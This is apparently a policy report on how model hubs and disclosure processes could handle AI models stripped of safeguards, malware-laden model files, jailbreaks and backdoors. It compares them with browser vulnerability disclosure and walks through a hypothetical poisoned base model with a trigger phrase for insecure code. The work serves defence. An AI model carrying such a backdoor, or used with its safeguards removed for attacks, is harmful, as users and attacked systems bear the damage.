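In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face, about 0.2% of its public models, had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the AI news site Transformer. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 models for one recent method of removing safeguards, up from about 600 in 2024.

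Both figures are rough. Uploaders may leave out the tags, so counts based on them can miss models. But several quantized copies of one altered model may count separately.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards. So did models that other people explicitly offered for attacks. The makers of one said it had produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

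Perhaps nobody had reported the others. But if Hugging Face acts mainly on a model's name, uploaders will learn to choose different names. The company has faced complaints about inconsistency before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that it had taken down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden.

GitHub has a better way to judge purpose. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says that the company considers how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation says, which sites it links to and what support its maintainers give. A model hub could apply the same test to distinguish someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result with a research paper from someone who helps customers write ransomware.

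#### The case for hosting them

The developer of a tool for removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports that he also says most demand comes from legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, and his claim is hard to check because downloads don't show what people do with a model. But Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models are useful to professionals who investigate security flaws, even though he is critical of Hugging Face's hosting.

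Hugging Face's experience supports part of this argument. When its staff tried to analyze the July intrusion with Anthropic's closed models, the models refused much of the work because the records were full of real attack commands, so the team ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence that they need one without safeguards, since Hugging Face doesn't mention removing any from GLM-5.2.

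#### The case against

Woodward calls models without safeguards "a natural magnet for the bad guys". A determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help, but offering finished models on a large website makes them easy for anyone to get. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, and points out that nobody can control a model after its release.

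WNYC reports that removing a model's safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has become far more accessible in recent months. As this gets easier, taking copies without safeguards off the hub protects the public less, but it also hinders researchers less, since they can make their own.

Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher who has studied how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He wants researchers to explore ways of customizing models without removing almost every restriction. That might suit a security team that needs help with malware but has no use for a model that also helps with other crimes. Hubs would still have to decide what to do with the thousands of models already uploaded.

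A reasonable policy would be for hubs to remove models that their makers offer for use in attacks. Hubs would continue to host other models that lack safeguards, but keep them out of trending lists and recommendations. Researchers could still find these models, and fewer people would come across them by accident. This would do little to stop a criminal who already knows what to search for.

### Where Civitai's banned models went

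A hub can also ban a whole category of models, whatever their stated purpose. Civitai, which specializes in image models, banned models of real people in 2025, after people had used the site's models to create nonconsensual pornography and payment processors had put pressure on the company. 404 Media found in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

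Transformer's follow-up, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, found dozens of models on Hugging Face explicitly designed to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. These models broke the site's existing policy, so Hugging Face didn't need a new rule to act on the worst of them.

The count shows that one hub's ban won't remove a model from the internet, but the ban may still have had some effect, because some of Civitai's users may have given up rather than follow the models to the new site. Nobody has reported how many followed.

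Civitai's rule against models of real people is easier to apply than a ban on models "designed" for abuse. A reviewer only has to decide whether a model depicts a real person, which is often clear from its name. However, the rule also removes harmless parody.

It also misses general-purpose image models, which can do similar damage from a photograph. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request. A model's name may not reveal this, so the hub has to test the model. It could start with the most popular image models, as AI Forensics did.

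Malicious files move between hubs, as they do between extension stores. By the time Faisal reported on the five infected models, Hugging Face had disabled them, but a copy of one was still available from Ollama, which distributes models and makes a program to run them. Hubs could catch exact copies by sharing the hashes of files they remove. This should work well for malware, since all hubs presumably want to block password stealers, but for models of real people it would only work between hubs with similar rules.

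### Which extension-store controls fit

Most of the controls that extension stores use suit the search for malicious files. Fewer help with judging purpose.

| Control | Files that attack the downloader | Models made to harm others |
|---|---|---|
| Check before publication | Hold each new file until its scan finishes | Practical only for a few clearly banned categories |
| Readable code | Require a format that holds only data, and display any separate code | No equivalent, because reviewers can't read a purpose in the weights |
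| Review after a change | Scan every new version | Check again if the weights, name or advertised use changes |
| Search for related uploads | Look for the same code elsewhere | Look at the uploader's other models and known derivatives |
| Remote disabling | Runtimes could warn about known bad files | Users who chose the model would ignore or avoid it |

Holding files until the scan finishes would usually delay their release by only a few minutes, and it would prevent people from downloading unchecked files. A person could review flagged files before the hub released them, starting with the most suspicious. False alarms would sometimes hold up legitimate developers, so the hub would need enough staff to avoid the delays that angered Chrome's extension developers.

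Hugging Face already rescans a repository after each change, so an attacker can't pass one scan and then swap in malware unchecked. This protects many people, because programs often fetch a model by name and get the current version. Users can avoid unexpected changes by specifying an exact version.

Hugging Face's documentation doesn't mention rescanning old files when the scanners improve. A malicious file that the pickle scanner missed could therefore stay marked as clean for years if nobody changed the repository. A hub could recheck old files periodically, as Google does with extensions. Hugging Face should be able to do this if an outside researcher can scan all of its public repositories.

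Reviews of a model's purpose should also apply only to a particular version. Otherwise an uploader could win approval for a harmless model and then replace its weights, or keep the weights and start advertising them for hacking. A corrected spelling mistake shouldn't prompt a new review, but a new owner should, given what happened to users of the Chrome extension QuickLens after its sale.

When a hub removes a model because of its purpose, it makes sense to check the uploader's other models next. Hugging Face seems either not to have done this in October or to have decided that the other models were acceptable without saying why. If hubs published a short reason for each removal, uploaders would know what isn't allowed and other hubs would know what to look for.

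## Reporting and fixing security flaws in browsers

Browser makers make mistakes in their own code, and outsiders find some of them. Someone who discovers that a web page can take over a browser could publish the discovery, sell it to attackers or tell the maker. Browser makers encourage finders to tell them through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline.

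### One flaw, from report to reward

Suppose a researcher builds a web page that makes Chrome use memory it has already freed, a mistake that can let an attacker run code. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* and Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describe what happens next:

1. The researcher fills in a private form and attaches the smallest test page that triggers the flaw. A report without a demonstration gets low priority.
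2. Google triages the report. It filters out spam and duplicates, runs the test page on the affected versions, rates the severity and assigns a developer. This used to take a person anywhere from 5 to more than 30 minutes, and software now does much of it.
3. The developer fixes the flaw, often starting from a solution that AI agents propose. The fix goes into Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, where anyone can read it.
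4. Google copies urgent fixes into the current version of Chrome and sends out an update. The release notes credit the researcher and give the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier. Users are protected once they restart the browser.
5. A panel decides on a reward.
6. Google opens the original report to the public, usually 14 weeks after the fix went into Chromium.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how Mozilla rates the severity of security flaws. A flaw is "high" if ordinary browsing can trigger it, "moderate" if the victim would have to do something unusual and complicated, and "low" if it is merely annoying. "Critical" means a high-rated flaw that is already public or that attackers already use. Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit certain kinds of memory error with enough effort, and generally doesn't build a working attack to check. This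 saves time and avoids underrating a dangerous flaw. But attackers normally have to combine a high-rated flaw with others to take over Firefox, because the browser confines each website to a sandbox, a process with few privileges.

Google promises to respond promptly to researchers and fix flaws within a sensible time, and asks for reasonable notice before they publish. Researchers get public credit and sometimes a lot of money. TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million* reports that Google pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome and paid $17.1 million across all its programs in 2025. The Chromium project concedes in its FAQ that exploit brokers may pay more, but says that they are also paying for the researcher's silence and that their customers may use the flaw against activists and dissidents.

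Delaying publication doesn't always keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. In May 2026, technical details of a 42-month-old Chromium flaw became public by accident, and a working exploit followed. Daily Security Review's *Chromium Service Worker PoC Exploit Published for 42-Month-Old Bug* reported that Chrome, Edge and Brave still had no fix on May 22.

### Why researchers set deadlines

If a software maker alone decides when a flaw becomes public, it can put off the fix for as long as it likes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, therefore gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before the team makes it public. The team argues that attackers may already know about the flaw and that makers need an incentive to hurry (Google Project Zero, 2019).

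Until 2021, Project Zero allowed 90 days between its report and publication. It then added 30 days for users to install the fix, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*. Publishing the details as soon as a fix is out can help attackers reach people who haven't updated. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* works like this, counting from the day of the report:

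| What the maker does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a fix on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Asks for extra time and releases a fix by day 104 | Day 120 |
| Releases no fix by day 90 and gets no extra time | Day 90 |
| Fixes a flaw that attackers already use by day 7 | 30 days after the fix |

The two sides can also agree to publish earlier.

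In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing the existence of each report within about a week of sending it. The public list names the recipient, the product and the deadline. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, explains that many products contain components from other companies. A chip maker might fix its driver on time, but a phone's owner remains at risk until the phone's maker adds the fix to an update and the owner installs it. With early notice, the phone's maker can ask about the fix and plan for it.

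Makers don't seem to leave Google Project Zero's reports open for years. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* showed no open reports on March 17, 2026. The list goes back to June 2025, so makers had fixed or otherwise closed every report within about nine and a half months. Some makers may still have missed the 90-day deadline, and the closed reports include any whose flaws a maker declined to fix.

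### Full disclosure, coordination or silence

Supporters of full disclosure would publish a flaw immediately. They argue that users can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and that embarrassment makes companies act. Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that most users can't do much before a fix exists, while publication helps attackers who lacked the skill to find the flaw themselves.

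Exploit brokers want flaws kept secret because a flaw loses most of its value to their customers once the browser's maker fixes it. Secrecy can also help defenders, and Google can keep a report closed indefinitely if its details should never become public. It rarely does so because developers of other Chromium-based products rely on these reports.

Deadlines also have critics. In *Policy and Disclosure*, a Hacker News discussion of the 2025 change, the maintainer of libxslt, a library for converting web documents, complained that Project Zero puts pressure on volunteers. Others replied that the flaws exist whether or not Project Zero finds them. That is true, but a deadline doesn't give volunteers more time to fix them. Deadlines work best on companies that could fix a flaw in time but would otherwise put other work first.

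The security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), he objected that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products. A reader, Ian McKellar, replied that half the flaws listed under the new policy were in Google's own products, and that Project Zero's credibility depends on holding Google to the same standard as other companies.

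### The patch gap in Chromium

Chromium's developers work in public, so a fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users receive the update. The time between the public fix and the update is called the patch gap. In *The Chromium Chronicle #32* (2023), Ressler tells Chrome developers not to bother disguising a fix, because attackers will see through it. She also warns them not to delay a fix just because the flaw is old, since an old flaw becomes much easier to exploit once the fix is public.

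In 2019, István Kurucsai of the security company Exodus Intelligence identified an exploitable flaw from a fix to V8, the part of Chromium that runs JavaScript. The developers had made the fix in August, but Chrome users were not due to get it until September 10, according to cur.at's *Security researchers expose another instance of Chrome patch gapping*. The gap was 10 to 40 days.

In April 2021, a researcher named Agarwal used a fix in Chromium's public code to work out how to exploit another V8 flaw, then posted the exploit on GitHub. The fix was about a week old, and The Record reported that Chrome and Edge still lacked it. According to The Record's *Another Chrome and Edge exploit published online* (2021), someone published an exploit for a different V8 flaw later that week, and it also worked in Vivaldi and Opera.

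After Google updates Chrome, other products that contain Chromium still need their own updates. Many desktop programs use Electron, a framework that includes Chromium. Recast Software describes a case in which Electron got a fix for a flaw months after Chrome and Edge did. The flaw was already public in Chrome's release notes, so an attacker didn't need to infer it from a code change.

This is the browser example closest to the relationship between a base model and its derivatives. If a developer publishes a corrected model and explains what was wrong, attackers learn what to try on every fine-tune of the old one. Makers of browsers built on Chromium are better placed to respond than fine-tuners are, because they can read the flaw reports before the public can and can often copy the changed code into their products. A fine-tuner may not be told about the flaw, and has to redo the fine-tune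 on the corrected model to get the correction.

### What AI-found flaws did to the system

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla find 22 security flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find 271 more, which it fixed in Firefox 150, according to its announcement, quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some of the flaws Mozilla found with AI were 15 or 20 years old.

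Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Only 41 of the 423 came from outside reports. Public records make the change hard to see because Mozilla groups flaws that it finds itself under shared CVE numbers. In Firefox 150, three CVE numbers covered 316 of these flaws.

Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. One flaw that it found with AI was over 13 years old. It could let an attacker who had already taken over a web page's process read files on the user's computer.

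Most of the flaws were already there and both companies were searching much harder, so these numbers don't mean that browsers suddenly became more dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla hadn't seen any flaws that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that the flaws are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". That seems too optimistic for now. The count rose from 22 to 271 within months, thanks to a better model and a better search method, so when a search finds nothing, there may still be flaws that a better model would find. Developers also keep adding code, which can introduce new flaws.

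#### Too many reports

Mozilla's researchers had tried older models, but these raised too many false alarms. The newer ones run inside software that lets them write a test and check whether it triggers the suspected flaw. An outsider can skip that step and submit whatever a chatbot suggests. A plausible report takes minutes to produce and much longer to disprove.

By March 2026, Google had received more flaw reports for Chrome than in all of 2025. It automated much of its triage, which it estimates saves developers hundreds of hours a month. According to SecurityWeek, Google now pays a base reward of $500 for a memory flaw, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit, and prefers a short report with proof to a long explanation.

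Mozilla announced similar changes in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026). To qualify for a reward, researchers must now supply a test that reproduces the flaw. Mozilla also reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find a flaw, because outsiders had been racing to report flaws before the tools found them.

Paying less for easily found flaws makes sense when the browser maker's own AI would have found them anyway. Lower rewards could also make brokers' offers more tempting, though brokers presumably have little use for flaws that the maker is about to fix.

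On October 1, Google paused its separate open-source bounty program until 2027 because the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). The pause didn't affect Chrome's program.

#### Faster releases

Finding hundreds of flaws also means publishing hundreds of fixes for attackers to study. Browser makers have responded by releasing updates more often:

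| | Before | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A major version every four weeks, with weekly security updates since 2023 | A major version every two weeks from September 8, and a trial of two security updates a week |
| Firefox | A major version every four weeks, with one scheduled smaller update in between | Weekly smaller updates from Firefox 151, then a major version every two weeks from September 1 |

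In *Fresher features, faster fixes* (2026), Mason and Ravichandran link Chrome's new schedule to the growing number of fixes and the patch gap. They list Microsoft and Brave among the companies adopting a similar pace. Mozilla has broader reasons for its weekly updates. In *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (2026), Meehan says the aim is to get fixes and new features to users sooner and more predictably. Mozilla had already needed up to six smaller updates for a single version (Mozilla, 2026).

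The new schedules shorten only part of the delay. Google says that triaging a flaw and fixing, testing and releasing the fix can take one or two days, but that fixes on the ordinary route still typically take weeks to reach most users. Some people then delay the update further by leaving the browser open for days. Google is working on a way to replace parts of Chrome while it runs, and Chrome on Macs now restarts itself to install an update if it has no open windows.

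### The PHP leak and the case for shorter deadlines

In October 2026, many organizations had to keep quiet for weeks about two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. One of the flaws let an attacker run code on some web servers without logging in. PHP's developers used the same kind of coordinated disclosure that browser developers use.

They had seen the first signs of this flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it at the time, each possible fix had drawbacks, and the security team worked by consensus, so progress stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure". On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif showed that attackers could exploit the flaw, and fixing it became a top priority.

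The team planned to release the fixes on Thursday, October 22. On Tuesday, screenshots of an attack tool and an anonymous post spread online, and the security company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP released the fixes on Wednesday instead. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

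The leak spread bad advice as well as alarm. Daubois writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026) that the rumors were right about the severity. But the most common advice, to turn off a particular setting, applied only to the other flaw. None of the articles he read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's advisory listed first.

The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, a software package supplier, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified shipping fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports don't hold up. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the official release (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE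 Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*). If attackers already knew about the flaw, waiting left everyone exposed. However, a supplier that ships a fix early protects its own customers while letting new attackers study the fix before everyone else has it.

Ninety days may be too long now that AI can find flaws so quickly. One reader of Schneier's 2025 post thought it might be, because AI is good at working out a flaw from its fix. The PHP case adds another reason, which is that an attacker might find a flaw at about the same time as friendly teams do. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported a further way to attack it within two weeks.

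Google Project Zero hasn't shortened its 90-day deadline. Its *Reporting Transparency* shows that Apple has until January 28, 2027 to fix flaws that the team reported on October 30, 2026. PHP's developers needed much of the 90 days, releasing their fix 71 days after Calif's report. They opened the proposed fix on September 25, and it eventually changed 390 files. A 30-day deadline would have expired on September 10, before they had a fix to release.

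## Reporting flaws in models that have already been copied

The developers of Chrome, Firefox and PHP can all end a disclosure by releasing a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version too, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it can't guarantee that users will adopt it. Companies that build on the model also inherit its flaws. Each step of the disclosure procedure changes when the product is a set of weights:

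1. A researcher reports the flaw in private. A flaw in Chrome goes to Google, but a flaw in a fine-tune may come from the fine-tuner, the base model's developer or the program that runs the model.
2. The recipient reproduces it. A model may give a harmful answer on one attempt and refuse on the next, so a good report shows how often the problem occurs. Open weights make this step easier, because the recipient can run exactly the same file. A closed model may have changed since the researcher tested it.
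3. The developer makes a fix. This may mean retraining part of the model and then checking that the retraining did no other damage.
4. Users get the fix. A model's users first have to hear about it, and then replace their old copy themselves.
5. The researcher publishes the details. Google Project Zero's usual 30-day wait after a fix would be far too short for a model, and even 300 days may not be enough.

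*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of statistical flaw reports at the hacker conference DEF CON. Participants read what a model was supposed to do, submitted statistical evidence that it did something else, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

### Which flaws have a fix

How badly the procedure breaks down depends on the flaw. The table is our own attempt to sort the possibilities.

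| Flaw | Does a fix exist? | Who can apply it? | Whom does publication help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in software that loads or serves models | Yes, an ordinary update | The software's maker, then its users | Mostly defenders, once the update is out |
| A backdoor or poisoned training data | Yes, a model rebuilt from clean weights or data | The developer, then the maker of each derivative | Defenders, if the trigger stays private at first |
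| Weak safeguards | Only in part | The developer, and companies that offer the model to customers | Mostly people attacking those companies' products |
| A dangerous capability | Not for existing copies | The developer, in its next model | Both sides |

Browser-style disclosure works well for software bugs. *Disclosures*, the security company Mindgard's own tally, lists 156 flaws that Mindgard reported in AI systems and tools. The companies responsible accepted 132 and have fixed 98 of those, about three-quarters.

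A backdoor is harder to remove, though almost every user would want it gone. The developer can return to an earlier version of the model or clean the training data and retrain, but anyone who fine-tuned the infected model then has to repeat that work on the replacement. Publishing the names and hashes of the infected files helps users avoid them, but if the notice also includes the trigger, anyone can exploit the copies that users haven't replaced.

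People usually discover weak safeguards through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They can do this for a closed model because every prompt passes through the company's servers. With open weights, a company that offers the model to customers can still filter their prompts, but someone who runs their own copy can remove the safeguards, so they don't need a jailbreak. Keeping a jailbreak secret therefore mainly protects both products built on the model and other developers' models that share the weakness.

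No update can take a dangerous capability away from someone who already has the file. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests two partial remedies. The developer can stop offering the model for download, which slows its spread, and release a safer replacement so that the old model becomes obsolete sooner. Most users would probably switch to a good replacement, but attackers would keep the old model. Publishing the flaw would help others identify which model to look for, but it would also give defenders time to prepare. A researcher should probably tell the developer, the hubs hosting the model and a government body before publishing.

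### Where researchers can report a flaw

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Model extraction, in which an attacker copies a closed model by querying it, was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 27% for jailbreaks. Extraction is hardly a concern for a developer that gives its weights away, so even good policies may be a poor fit for open models.

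According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks in August 2026. Both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. A similar agreement for an open-weight model would be harmful because it would stop the researcher from warning the makers of derivatives. Anthropic's newer program for jailbreaks related to hacking would suit open models better. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

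Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also suspect that companies avoid creating a written record that could help someone sue them for negligence. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated response.

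Researchers can also go to organizations that accept reports about any company's systems. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems, including those of the developers:

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Coordinates with other organizations | Allows publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security programs at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Security flaws in their own systems | Yes | Yes |
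| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents in its own systems | Not indicated | Not indicated |
| CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University | Security flaws in any system | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | Yes | Not indicated |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI | Incidents in any system | Yes | Not indicated |
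| Mozilla's 0DIN bounty program | Flaws in any system | Yes | Yes |
| The databases AVID, AIID and AIAAIC | Flaws or incidents in any system | Not indicated | Yes |
| The OECD's incident monitor | Flaws and incidents in any system | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the twelve let researchers stay anonymous. The forms range from 7 fields to 53. Although some developers promise to coordinate, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

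It is hard to tell how many reports about open-weight models these organizations have handled. Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents, up to the end of 2024, from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and could link 320 of them to companies in their study. Most of the incidents involved harmful content, not the technical flaws that companies prefer to hear about. Bozdemir writes in *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* that HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, saw valid AI-related reports rise 210% in a year.

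None of the twelve systems belongs to a model hub. Hugging Face's ordinary reporting process opens a public discussion, which suits complaints about offensive content but would reveal a backdoor to everyone. Hubs need a private channel for security reports about the models they host, with staff who can contact the developer and the makers of derivative models.

### The proposal for a coordination center

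Much of the recent work on reporting AI flaws grew out of a 2024 workshop on testing by outsiders, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposes standardized reports, legal protection for researchers and a center that would pass reports to everyone affected.

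Many flaws affect several models, so standardized reports would save researchers from describing the same flaw differently for each company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms to notify a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

A **safe harbor** is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test in good faith. HackerOne published a standard version for AI in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Researchers need this less for open weights, because they can test a model on their own machines without risking an account ban. But a company's promise can't protect researchers from criminal prosecution. Even possessing synthetic child sexual abuse material can be a crime, so a researcher who finds that an image model produces it may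 not be able to legally keep or send the evidence.

A coordination center would tag each report with the models and harms involved, and organizations would subscribe to the tags they care about. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to reports about its model Llama 3.3. The maker of a Llama fine-tune could subscribe to the same tag, and the center wouldn't need to know who they are. This would help conscientious makers, but it wouldn't reach someone who uploaded a fine-tune two years ago and lost interest.

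In July 2026, many of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that puts part of this plan into practice. The person reporting a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the researcher to the authorities and doesn't take the report. Otherwise, the researcher fills in at least six fields, and the tool produces a report that other organizations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the models named. One of them is CERT/CC, whose staff can review the report, alert affected companies and assign a CVE number. This number would be especially useful for an open-weight model, because its derivatives may have thousands of different names.

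When FLARE-AI was released, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organizations. It didn't deal with flaws that spread through fine-tuning, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. They warn that a central store of reports on unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so the tool doesn't keep reports by default.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a more powerful center. It would grade the severity of each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and governments at the same time, set a publication deadline, and pay researchers from a fund that the developers finance. Independent grading would stop developers from playing down their own flaws. But for open weights, the deadline would need a different purpose, because pressuring a developer won't fix copies it doesn't control.

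### A backdoor with a 90-day deadline

Suppose a researcher discovers that someone poisoned the training data of a popular base model. When a certain phrase appears in a prompt, the model writes computer code with a hidden security hole. The model has 1,000 derivatives on one hub. A 90-day disclosure could work like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends the developer and CERT/CC the model's hash, the trigger and the share of attempts on which it works |
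| 7 | The developer confirms the backdoor, checks its other releases, and tells the hub and the largest companies serving the model, which can block the trigger |
| 14 | The hub has a list of likely derivatives, tests the most popular ones and contacts their makers in private |
| 21 | The developer and the hub publicly name the infected files, but not the trigger |
| 60 | The developer releases a corrected base model, and makers of derivatives start to rebuild |
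| 90 | The researcher publishes the full details |

The public warning about a backdoored model comes long before the fix, because people can switch to another model the same day. This order is unusual for browser flaws. If the warning leaves out the backdoor's trigger, attackers learn which model to investigate but don't get a working attack. If someone is already exploiting the backdoor, the warning should go out immediately.

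Lineage records determine how many makers the hub can contact. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that anyone can list a base model's declared fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. But only about a quarter of the site's models declare a parent in usable form. At that rate, the list would contain about 260 of the 1,000 derivatives, and the hub would have to look for the other 740 with ancestry tests. The hub should label each derivative "possibly affected" until it has been tested for the backdoor, since fine-tuning may have removed it.

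Many derivatives would still be unrepaired on day 90. Some copies of Mozilla's root list kept an urgently removed CA for more than a year, even though their maintainers only had to edit a list. A fine-tuner has to find the old training data and pay for computing power. The researcher could therefore give the trigger only to hubs and established security teams on day 90, and publish it later. Until then, everyone else would have to trust those teams' test results. A hub could reduce this problem by testing any maker's model on request without revealing the trigger.

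The schedule also depends on the base model's developer being honest. If the developer might have planted the backdoor, the researcher should report it to CERT/CC and the hub first, because a private warning would give a guilty developer time to destroy evidence.

### Can a hub warn people who have already downloaded a model?

Hugging Face's documentation doesn't describe a way to notify everyone who has downloaded a model. According to Hugging Face's *Notifications*, users can watch a person or organization and receive a notice when someone opens a discussion or proposes a change in any of its repositories. They can't watch an individual model. A developer could warn its watchers by opening a discussion, but most people who download a model probably don't watch its developer.

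Hugging Face displays the link to a new version as a banner on the old model's page. People who have already downloaded the old model will see the banner only if they return to that page, and they have little reason to return if their model works.

Gated models are an exception, because Hugging Face offers their developers a report with the name and email address of each person who requested access, according to an unofficial copy of its documentation. Meta gates Llama and reviews people's information before giving them access on Hugging Face, so it could email all of them about a serious flaw. The email wouldn't reach people who got the model from someone else, such as a volunteer who published a quantized copy.

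The case of the five infected models on Hugging Face in November 2026 shows how people who have already downloaded a model learn of a problem with it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), by the researcher who found the infected models, told anyone who had downloaded one to check their computer and scan their model files. *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (Dobler, 2026) gave German readers similar advice. Someone who didn't read the security news could easily have missed both.

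In that case, the malicious parts lay outside the weights, so Düzgün's free tool can rebuild a clean file without changing the model. A backdoor in the weights can't be fixed so simply, which makes a quick warning more important.

Hubs could let people subscribe to security notices for individual models, and subscribe them by default when they download a model while logged in. For everyone else, the program that runs the model could regularly download a public list of infected files' hashes and compare them with the hashes of the files on the user's machine. The user would get a warning without telling anyone which models they have. The list would need separate entries for infected derivatives.

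### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer that can't repair released copies has a strong reason to take more precautions before release. The UK AI Security Institute considers two among the most important: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, and letting auditors modify the model as an attacker would.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A keyword search flagged documents that might concern biological threats, and a small classifier could then pick out the harmless ones to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

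O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the biology. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about as well in unrelated subjects.

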